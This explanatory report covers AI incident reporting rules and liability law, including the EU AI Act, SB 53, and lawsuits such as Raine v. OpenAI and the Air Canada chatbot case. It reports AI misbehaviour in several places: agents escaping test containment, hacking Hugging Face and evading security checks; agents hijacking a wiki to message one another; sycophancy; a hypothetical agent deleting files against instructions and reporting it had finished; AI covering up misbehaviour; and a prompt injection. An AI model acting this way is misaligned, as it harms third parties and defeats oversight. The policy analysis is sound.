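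- Someone gains access to a model's weights (its internal numbers), alters them or removes them without authorization, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

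A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It can come from people or from the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that the law's findings mention dangers from "both malicious uses and malfunctions".

The fourth kind comes closest, in any of these laws, to a category for failures that originate in the model. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) also identifies it as the only trigger in either the AI Act or SB 53 that clearly applies without confirmed harm. But it is narrow, because a model can do a lot of damage without deceiving its developer, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it recognised that a company was real and attacked it anyway.

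The fourth kind also applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." Without that exclusion, a laboratory that tests its models for deception would have to report every test that elicited it.

SB 53's reporting requirement applies whether or not the developer has released the model, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The largest developers must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The state could therefore learn about a dangerous tendency before it causes a reportable incident, if the developer has assessed it.

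New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The RAISE Act that its legislators passed in June 2025 counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if the behavior was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. That wording would have described the agents at Hugging Face well. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, though it keeps a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

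### A break-in during a test

Suppose that a company is testing an agent internally, and the agent breaks into another company and takes passwords and private code. Nobody is hurt. The developer's duty to report depends on where it is and what it has released:

| Rule | Must the developer report? | Where the cause would go |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Almost certainly not, because the agent isn't a high-risk system on the market | Only a link to the AI system is needed |
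| Article 55 and the Code | Probably, if the model is on the market and the harm is serious | Root cause analysis in the final report |
| SB 53 | Only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | The reason the incident qualifies, plus a short description |

The Code's five-day deadline covers cyberattacks, but the meaning of "serious" could matter a great deal. The Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its harm. A developer might therefore argue that a break-in with no lasting damage doesn't qualify. That argument would be difficult for OpenAI to make. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that code was run on 41 production servers and four private code repositories were downloaded. The harm to Anthropic's victims is harder to judge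 because Anthropic has published less about it.

Under SB 53, the Hugging Face break-in might count as deception. METR and Redwood found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion for tests might not apply. But OpenAI could reply that it had deliberately turned off some safeguards, or that the evasion didn't show a greater risk of catastrophe. The case against Anthropic's models is weaker, since Anthropic found no firm evidence that they lied to it.

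The same break-in could therefore be reported as a cyberattack in Brussels and as deception in California, and neither label would show how far the model's own tendencies were to blame. The OECD monitor's AI-generated entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), uses a third label, attributing the attack to the AI system's "malfunction during testing".

### The German wiki

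A failure that originates in the model and has no measurable victim is even harder to report. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it misalignment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, such behaviour "has no obvious reporting clock", because nobody has demonstrated a concrete harm.

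OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, but neither has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy. The Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay", as required. Outside researchers had discovered the agents' posts. A system that relies on developers to report incidents will miss those the developers don't notice.

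The wiki might count as a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. However, companies have to report near misses only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. The wiki could have been an early warning of the message boards that OpenAI's agents used in the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have had to recognise the connection.

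Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI said it is "past time" to define standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". In September, OpenAI promised a framework within weeks. A useful framework would have to cover incidents like this one, where the model's behaviour is the only thing to report.

### Whether the research exemption covers testing

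The dispute over unreleased models concerns Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. For this reason, Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules.

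This argument is strong for OpenAI's unreleased research model, on which most of the attacking agents ran. But around 35 of the 700 agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, the tests didn't take place before release. The missing safeguards wouldn't change that, because the Code treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model. The same question arises for Claude Opus 4.7, but the exemption would fit Anthropic's internal research model much better.

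Article 55's reference to development doesn't settle whether the duty begins before the developer releases anything. People who think the Act reaches further can point out that the article requires providers to assess the risks of developing their models as well as those of selling and using them, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The Code likewise requires providers to track incidents along "the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model's release, but a voluntary code can't override an exemption in the Act.

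The last sentence of Article 2(8) gives them another argument: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The agents' attacks on Hugging Face took place in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. OpenAI and Anthropic planned simulations, and their agents left them. The wording allows a company in that position to have lighter duties than one that planned a real-world test and watched it carefully, though that would be an odd result.

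The exemption is sensible, since few people would want a university to file paperwork for every failed experiment. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act often fails to take account of how AI researchers work. Burdening researchers is much less of a concern under Article 55, because the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

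For an investigator, the release date is a poor cutoff for reporting. Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whichever model the agents ran on. Developers should also do their most dangerous testing before release, so exempting unreleased models removes the duty to report at the stage when a new tendency is most likely to appear. OpenAI partly accepts this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies the company's risk assessments to some internal-only models that might get around oversight.

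### The Commission's inquiries

Both companies told EU officials about the break-ins, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The Commission was already in talks with them on 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The break-ins happened before that date, but the duties had applied since August 2025.

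The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. These topics mostly concern containment and oversight. Outside evaluation could reveal a model's tendencies, but Virkkunen did not mention training. On 9 October the Commission also convened its panel of scientific advisers to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

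Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In that case, the Commission wouldn't have to prove that either company should have filed an incident report. It would still have to overcome the research exemption, which legal experts doubt it can do. It would also need to decide what a proper risk assessment should have found, which depends on what caused the incidents. If earlier warnings revealed a tendency in the models,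 the companies should have assessed both that tendency and the network.

### Whether a form should name the cause

A first report can reasonably leave out the cause, because companies can quickly establish which systems an agent entered and when, but need longer to find out why. Anthropic took about six weeks to revise its first account of its break-ins. If a form had required a cause within five days, Anthropic would have reported an operational failure, and people might have kept citing that explanation after the company revised it. The Code avoids this by postponing the root cause analysis to the final report.

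Neutral wording also makes companies more willing to report. The Code states that filing a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and aviation investigators examine near misses under a similar no-blame principle. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine industries, including nuclear power and medicine. They found that a single system rarely both helps an industry learn and holds companies accountable, because people report less freely to an agency that might punish them. They propose running separate systems for the two purposes. The US aviation regulator, for example, has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers.

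In the EU, a company must explain the root cause of an incident to the same office that can fine it. This gives the company a reason to choose the cause that sounds easiest to fix. It might blame an open network connection, which it has already closed by the time it files the report, rather than a tendency in the AI model, which would raise the question of whether customers should still be using the model.

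The main argument for a separate field on the model's behaviour in the final report is that regulators could otherwise miss a shared cause. Three companies could each truthfully report a network error, and the AI Office might never learn that all three models had ignored signs that they were attacking a real target. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a root cause, as EU rules already require banks to do with computer failures, but regulators can do this only if companies record the cause.

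The field could use the propensities that the Code already lists. A company would say whether the model showed any of them, whether it repeated the behaviour when the company replayed the situation, and whether other models did the same. "Not yet known" would have to be an acceptable answer, especially under Article 73, because a firm that builds triage software on a rented model may have no way to test the model. The Code partly addresses this by requiring model developers to make it easier for such firms to report incidents to them.

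Companies couldn't easily use such a field to blame the machine, because under Article 55 the company that made the model files the report.

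## Who is liable: user misuse, autonomous AI and defective products

A company can leave the cause vague in an incident report, but a lawsuit determines whether anyone has to pay. Defendants in AI cases have argued that the user misused the system, and occasionally that the system acted on its own. Plaintiffs increasingly respond that the product was defective. The view of AI as a tool appears in all of these arguments, and it sometimes hurts the case of the company selling the AI.

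### Two meanings of "cause"

Many of the claims are for negligence, or carelessness that injures somebody. California law makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). To win, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had a duty to be careful, fell short of it and so caused the harm.

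Lawyers divide causation into two parts. Cause in fact is roughly the but-for test. Proximate cause limits how far responsibility extends, and usually depends on whether that kind of harm was foreseeable. Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits a van that happens to be full of fireworks, and the bang startles a man off a ladder two streets away. He would not have fallen if the driver had stopped, but a court might well decide that his injury is too remote for the driver to be liable.

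Whether something is the "proximate cause" of a harm is a judgement about fairness, although the word "cause" makes it sound like a finding of fact. Someone who reads that a chatbot "was not the proximate cause" of a death may conclude that it made no difference, when the court decided only that its maker doesn't have to pay.

Juries can also divide fault between several parties. If a jury assigns 70% to a developer and 30% to a user, the shares add up to 100% because the jury is dividing the damages between them. Unlike the but-for figures for the invented database, these shares don't measure how much harm each party could have prevented.

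### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, calling his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" in their complaint. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegations that he began using ChatGPT for homework, came to confide in it, and eventually received information from it about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

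In a court filing on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said it was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it.

According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, OpenAI also blamed the harm at least partly on Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company's terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

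OpenAI's filing makes two separate defences. The first is that ChatGPT didn't cause Adam's death. The second is that even if it contributed, OpenAI shouldn't be liable because of how Adam was using it. Defence lawyers commonly list every argument they might later want, so the filing is poor evidence of what anyone at OpenAI thinks happened.

"Misuse" also has a much broader meaning in this filing than in accident analysis. It covers both a suicidal teenager who broke the terms of use and a man planning a massacre. OpenAI also faces a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, but the shooter still chose to carry it out, so the tool framing fits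 that case much better than the teenager's.

OpenAI's defence in Raine is weakest where it calls the misuse "unforeseeable". Under California law, misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if it was so unusual that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that writes a rule against using its chatbot for self-harm has foreseen that some people will try. If the complaint is accurate about the 200 flagged messages, OpenAI's own software had also detected self-harm as a subject in this user's conversations.

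Winning on foreseeability would not prove that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and the counts each side cites don't help much to settle that. Some of ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide may have come in messages telling him to seek help. But even a hundred such messages may have done little good if the rest of the conversation discouraged him from doing so. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that he would have lived without ChatGPT, but they don't rule it out. Researchers could give the same conversations to other models and compare the replies. That would show how this model affected the conversations, but not how much they contributed to his death.

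No court appears close to a decision. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) lists Raine among them. In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, the new judge was still approving the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), count eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October.

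### The sycophantic update

The coordinated cases concern GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* notes the families' allegation that GPT-4o's design was "sycophantic", meaning that the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI has admitted that one version of GPT-4o was sycophantic, but Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before that version was released. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after its release.

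In May 2025, OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no pre-release test for sycophancy, released the update.

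This episode is similar to the goblin one, but the stakes are higher. It shows that GPT-4o could become more agreeable than anybody intended. It doesn't show how sycophantic the earlier version that Adam used was, or whether sycophancy played any part in his death. The Raines would need evidence about that version.

The episode also makes both sides' accounts of the Raine case look incomplete. The family attributes the death to deliberate design, and OpenAI attributes it partly to a teenager's misuse, so both focus on someone's choice. The family has a good tactical reason to do this, since a jury is likely to be angrier about a choice than about a side effect. But OpenAI's explanation of the April update describes a third possibility, in which a company chooses a reward for a sensible reason and the model learns a harmful habit from it. OpenAI might still deserve to be held liable for such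 a habit, especially if it released the model without testing for the habit.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada made the best-known attempt to blame the machine, in a dispute over a refund. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline didn't accept requests after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot's words had been misleading.

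In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, since he had no reason to think that one part of the website was more trustworthy than another.

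Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. People often attribute that phrase to the airline, as the Senate committee in California did when it repeated a BBC article. The case is the most famous example of the "AI did it" defence, but Air Canada's argument was broader, because it would also have excused the airline for information from its human staff. It was also even less promising, because the airline gave no reason for it.

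The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything there. In this case, treating the chatbot as a tool helped the customer.

Nobody found out why Air Canada's chatbot gave the wrong answer. The company provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may have been a language model that invented a policy or an older program with an outdated script. The tribunal could hold the company responsible without identifying the cause. That is enough to decide on a refund, but it doesn't help engineers prevent similar errors.

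### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed a plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The committee reviewing the bill knew of no one who had won a case with this defence, so the law was a precaution. The bill's sponsor in the Assembly, Maggy Krell, connected it with chatbots and children's self-harm in a statement from her office, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

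Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about what an AI system did, which could leave a company unable to show what had happened. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The final text, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

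A developer can't escape liability by proving that its agent deleted files on its own. It can still argue that no reasonable test would have revealed this tendency, but then it has to explain what tests it ran, and a plaintiff can dispute whether they were good enough. An investigator would want the same information about the tests.

The statute doesn't misdescribe the cause, either. It binds only defendants, so a plaintiff can say that the model did something nobody asked for, and a court can accept this and still hold the developer liable if the plaintiff proves the rest of the case.

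Under AB 316, defendants can no longer blame the AI, but they may still blame a person, most likely the user. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case was misuse, so the law would barely affect it.

Because the statute also covers those who "used" AI, it applies to the small company with the deleted database. If its customers sued over their lost records, the company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone, but it could still blame the agent's developer.

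### "A tool, not a person"

A federal appeals court came close to adopting the tool framing in August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a web browser with an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site and, when that failed, sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in Masnick, 2026, *Ninth Circuit*). That meant the users, and probably not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers.

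The ruling concerns the word "whoever" in a 1986 law. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026), the judges said they were not establishing a new legal regime for AI agents. The ruling also makes sense in this case, because a user who asks the assistant to buy toilet paper wants it to visit a shop.

The amplifier view fits other cases less well. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. Nothing in Axios' account suggests that the user wanted anyone to hack anything, so saying that he used a tool to break into the system would attribute an intention to him without evidence.

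The hacking law punishes intentional access, so a break-in that no human intended may not violate it. Masnick reports a general consensus that OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to have broken the law when their agents entered other companies' systems, partly because no person decided to enter them. One of the judges in the Perplexity case asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters story carried by Stockopedia.

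### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale Law School professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that laws based on intention could leave the use of AI unpunished, since AI programs don't have intentions as humans do. They recommend two methods that courts already use when they can't tell what a person intended. A court can presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, trained and used the program took reasonable care.

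In either case, people and companies are liable. Ayres and Balkin compare a language model that falsely accuses somebody of crimes to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, because the model doesn't research its claims. Its designers should choose training material carefully, test for risks, install filters and answer for foreseeable misuse. Users should also take care, particularly when they publish what the model produces. Nobody should be able to reduce their legal duties by replacing a human assistant with an AI one.

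One argument is that subjective standards exist largely to protect human freedom. If people could lose a lawsuit for any false statement about a politician, they might also avoid making true ones. A program has no such freedom to protect, so the usual reason for asking what the speaker really knew doesn't apply.

Treating an AI as a "risky agent" lets a court describe the cause of harm accurately, because the court doesn't have to find a person who wanted the harm and can take the AI's learned behaviour into account. But it doesn't fully settle which people should pay. Ayres and Balkin liken the user of an AI agent to an employer, who is liable for what employees do in the course of their work even if the employer was careful. That is fair for an airline with a chatbot, but harsher on someone who rents an agent at home and can't know what behaviour it learned in training.

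Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reply that people who deny AI intention underestimate how loosely the law already uses the word. Corporations have no minds, yet courts convict them of crimes that require intent. For particular legal purposes, Gervais and Nay would treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, depending on factors such as how much it decided for itself and whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles, but the people behind the system would still be liable.

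The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Ayres and Balkin also allow courts to ascribe intentions to AI programs. Gervais and Nay's more useful contribution is to treat the system's behaviour as evidence about people. In 50 trials where an agent's attempts kept failing, they never saw it drift from its assigned goal. They argue that once such results are available, companies can't plausibly claim surprise when an agent finds a way around an obstacle. If a company still releases such an agent in a high-risk setting, the charge may rise from negligence to recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk.

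*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes designing AI agents to obey the law themselves. If the law required this, a court would have to decide whether the agent itself had broken a rule, and its ruling would record what the agent did as well as who should pay for it.

### Defective products

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the maker's conduct. In its strict form, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The defect can be a manufacturing error, an inadequate warning or an unsafe design. Design matters most for AI. Under a widely used American test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. This test shares some of the reasoning of negligence, since someone still has to decide what was reasonable and foreseeable.

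American courts long treated software as information or a service, which mostly kept it out of product liability. Gervais and Nay describe a change in cases such as *Garcia v. Character.AI*, which concerned the death of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. The company argued that its chatbot was a neutral tool for users' own creative expression. The judge let the case go ahead, focusing on the chatbot's design and whether the company should have foreseen that users would become dependent on it. This early ruling did not decide whether the chatbot caused the boy's death.

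Courts increasingly ask whether a feature resembles something that product law already covers, such as a warning or a safety mechanism, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). That makes it easier to sue over a missing safeguard than over a learned tendency. A plaintiff can easily describe an alternative design with a confirmation button, but needs evidence that usually only the developer has to describe an alternative way of training the model and show that it would have behaved better. Anthropic's comparison between the released Mythos 5 and a copy with more training on limits is the kind of evidence that would help, but few plaintiffs will have access to anything like it.

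So even a successful defective-product case may lead the developer only to add a button and leave the tendency in the model.

### The EU's new directive and the one it abandoned

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses some of these difficulties. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the software comes on a device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. The directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier products.

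A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

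The directive also makes cases easier to prove. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company may rebut each of these presumptions.

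One defence companies still have is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a developer can't rely on its own decision not to look for defects.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Even when a claimant can prove that a developer was careless, proving that the carelessness caused what the model did can be almost impossible if the model is opaque. The proposal would have let courts presume this link if it was reasonably likely, and let the developer try to disprove it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each country's own rules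 of proof.

### The wedding videos

An invented case shows how these rules differ. A man in an EU country manages his family's shared online drive. He asks a newly released agent to free up 20 gigabytes, telling it to delete only old installation files and to ask before touching anything else. Deleting those files frees up only 6 gigabytes. The agent then deletes his sister's wedding videos without asking and reports that it has finished. They were the only copies, and she pays a recovery firm €3,000 to restore them. The man had given the agent access to the whole drive when he could have limited it to one folder.

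| Claim | What the sister must show | The likeliest defence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by her brother | A careful person would have limited the agent's access | His instructions were clear and the agent ignored them |
| Negligence by the developer | Reasonable testing or safeguards would have prevented the deletion | Its tests were reasonable and revealed nothing |
| Defective product | The agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect | The agent worked as people should expect, or no one could have discovered the defect |

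The claim against her brother depends on how the agent was set up. He was probably careless if the setup page recommended limiting access and made it easy, but probably not if the agent required access to the whole drive before it would start. Even if he was negligent, he wasn't necessarily the only cause of the loss, because the videos would also have survived if the agent had followed his instructions.

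Whether the developer was negligent depends largely on its testing. Suppose that the agent makes this kind of mistake in one clean-up out of 500. A developer that ran 300 tests would have had a 55% chance of seeing no mistakes, and could then honestly say that the problem never came up. With 3,000 tests, the chance of missing it would have been about 0.25%. If customers run a million clean-ups, about 2,000 will go wrong, so 300 tests seem too few for a product on that scale. A court should ask how many tests the developer ran before accepting "we tested it and saw nothing" as a defence.

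The sister's best claim is probably that the product was defective. She doesn't have to explain how training produced the habit or prove that the developer was careless. An agent that deletes files after a clear instruction to ask first may well count as an obvious malfunction. If one clean-up in 500 fails and each failure costs €3,000, the average loss is €6 per clean-up. Keeping deleted files in a recycle bin for a month would cost much less. An American court weighing alternative designs would probably find this comparison persuasive too, though American product law is less clear about whether lost data counts as damaged property.

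Her brother's mistake would not reduce what the developer owes her under the directive, because a manufacturer is liable for all the damage that a defect and another person's conduct cause together. The result could change if the videos belonged to the brother, since a court may reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault. The agent's behaviour and permissions would be the same, but the developer would have much more to gain from arguing "user error".

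### Whether "user error" still pays

The law can hold people liable without finding that they caused all of the harm. An employer pays for a mistake made by its driver. Moffatt got a refund although nobody decided what was wrong with the chatbot, and the sister could win even if everyone agreed that the agent had disobeyed. The responsibility gap is also narrower for compensation than for moral blame, because strict liability doesn't require that anyone could have predicted the particular act.

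The law can also give companies a financial reason to blame users. Where fault is divided, each percentage point that a jury assigns to the user may save the company money. Admitting that a model has a recurring flaw could affect thousands of other claims, so blaming one user's settings costs the company far less, even when both explanations are true. No law described here forbids that argument, and it is sometimes correct.

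Lawsuits can partly offset this incentive. Chambers notes that companies may have to hand over internal tests and records of design decisions long before trial, even if they win. The threat of disclosure could make a company less eager to run revealing tests. Gervais and Nay reply that courts may treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as knowledge. But that is hard to prove against a company that ran some tests but not the right ones. A company can also settle, which may keep the records private.

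The EU directive weakens "user error" as a defence against an injured bystander's claim, but it protects only natural persons and excludes property and data used for professional purposes. It therefore doesn't cover most of the well-publicized agent incidents, because the victims were companies such as Replit's customer, PocketOS and Hugging Face. The hypothetical company whose customer database was deleted couldn't use the directive either. It would have to rely on national law and its contract with the agent's developer, and software contracts commonly limit the developer's liability.

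## Methods for tracing a failure to the model

To prevent a repeat, engineers need to know why a company's AI agent misbehaved, even though a court can order the company to pay without finding out. The engineers can learn a lot from fairly simple experiments if someone kept the right records.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow their approach from aviation, where investigators work back from a pilot's error to the conditions that led to it and the way the airline was run. They sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors, which stay the same from job to job, include the training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding (the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools). Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as an unclear request,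 excessive access or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the job. The agent may overlook or misunderstand something, choose badly, or carry out a good choice badly. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term "cognitive error" doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

The invented company that lost its customer records could use the framework like this:

| Factor | Possible contribution to the deletion | Records that would help |
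|---|---|---|
| System: training | Practice exercises rewarded deleting databases | Training documents, list of changes between versions |
| System: harness | Nothing told the agent to ask before deleting | System prompt, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual | Administrator's password, outdated database layout | The developer's request, permissions, state of the database |
| Cognitive | The agent didn't notice that the records were real, or noticed and deleted them anyway | The agent's written reasoning, commands and replies |

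These groups don't separate the model from its setup. System factors include the training, which shapes the model, and the harness, which a customer may have written. A cognitive error also has causes in the other two groups, so an investigator who stops at "the agent misunderstood" hasn't established whether the model was at fault.

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to give the exact model version, its settings, its tools and a log with private details removed. Developers should keep the full logs in case investigators ask for them. But logs can disappear quickly. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage. A company that noticed its missing records in the sixth week might find that the logs had been deleted too. Agents may also tamper with the evidence. In October 2026, METR warned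 that AI systems were starting to cover up misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their recording tools as critical infrastructure.

The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why these records matter. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. The public information shows that Copilot's filters missed the email, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for its user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Better filters would help in either case, but the two failures need different training.

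### Constraints instead of culprits

Safety engineers can also avoid settling on one cause too early by using STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats an accident as a loss of control, in which whatever should have kept a system within certain limits, called safety constraints, failed to do so. This can happen without anything breaking. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard.

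Analysts using this approach list the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, and look for unsafe actions. Then they work out how each unsafe action could happen. The controller may make bad decisions, or its information about what it controls may be wrong. Its commands may not reach their target, or feedback may arrive too late.

In the invented case, the constraint might be that nobody deletes live customer data without a backup and a second person's approval. The permissions, an approval step and the agent's training should each have enforced it, and the analyst records all three failures. If the agent mistook the live database for a practice one, a label reading "live customer data" might have prevented the deletion. The label would have made no difference if the agent already had that information.

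STAMP doesn't measure how much each failed control mattered. A thorough analyst can usually find many people who failed to enforce something, including the manager who set the budget. With such a long list, readers can overlook a dangerous tendency in the model. Barrett and colleagues also say their framework doesn't try to address alignment. The list is most useful for choosing what to change, one thing at a time, when rerunning the case.

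### What METR wants investigators to find out

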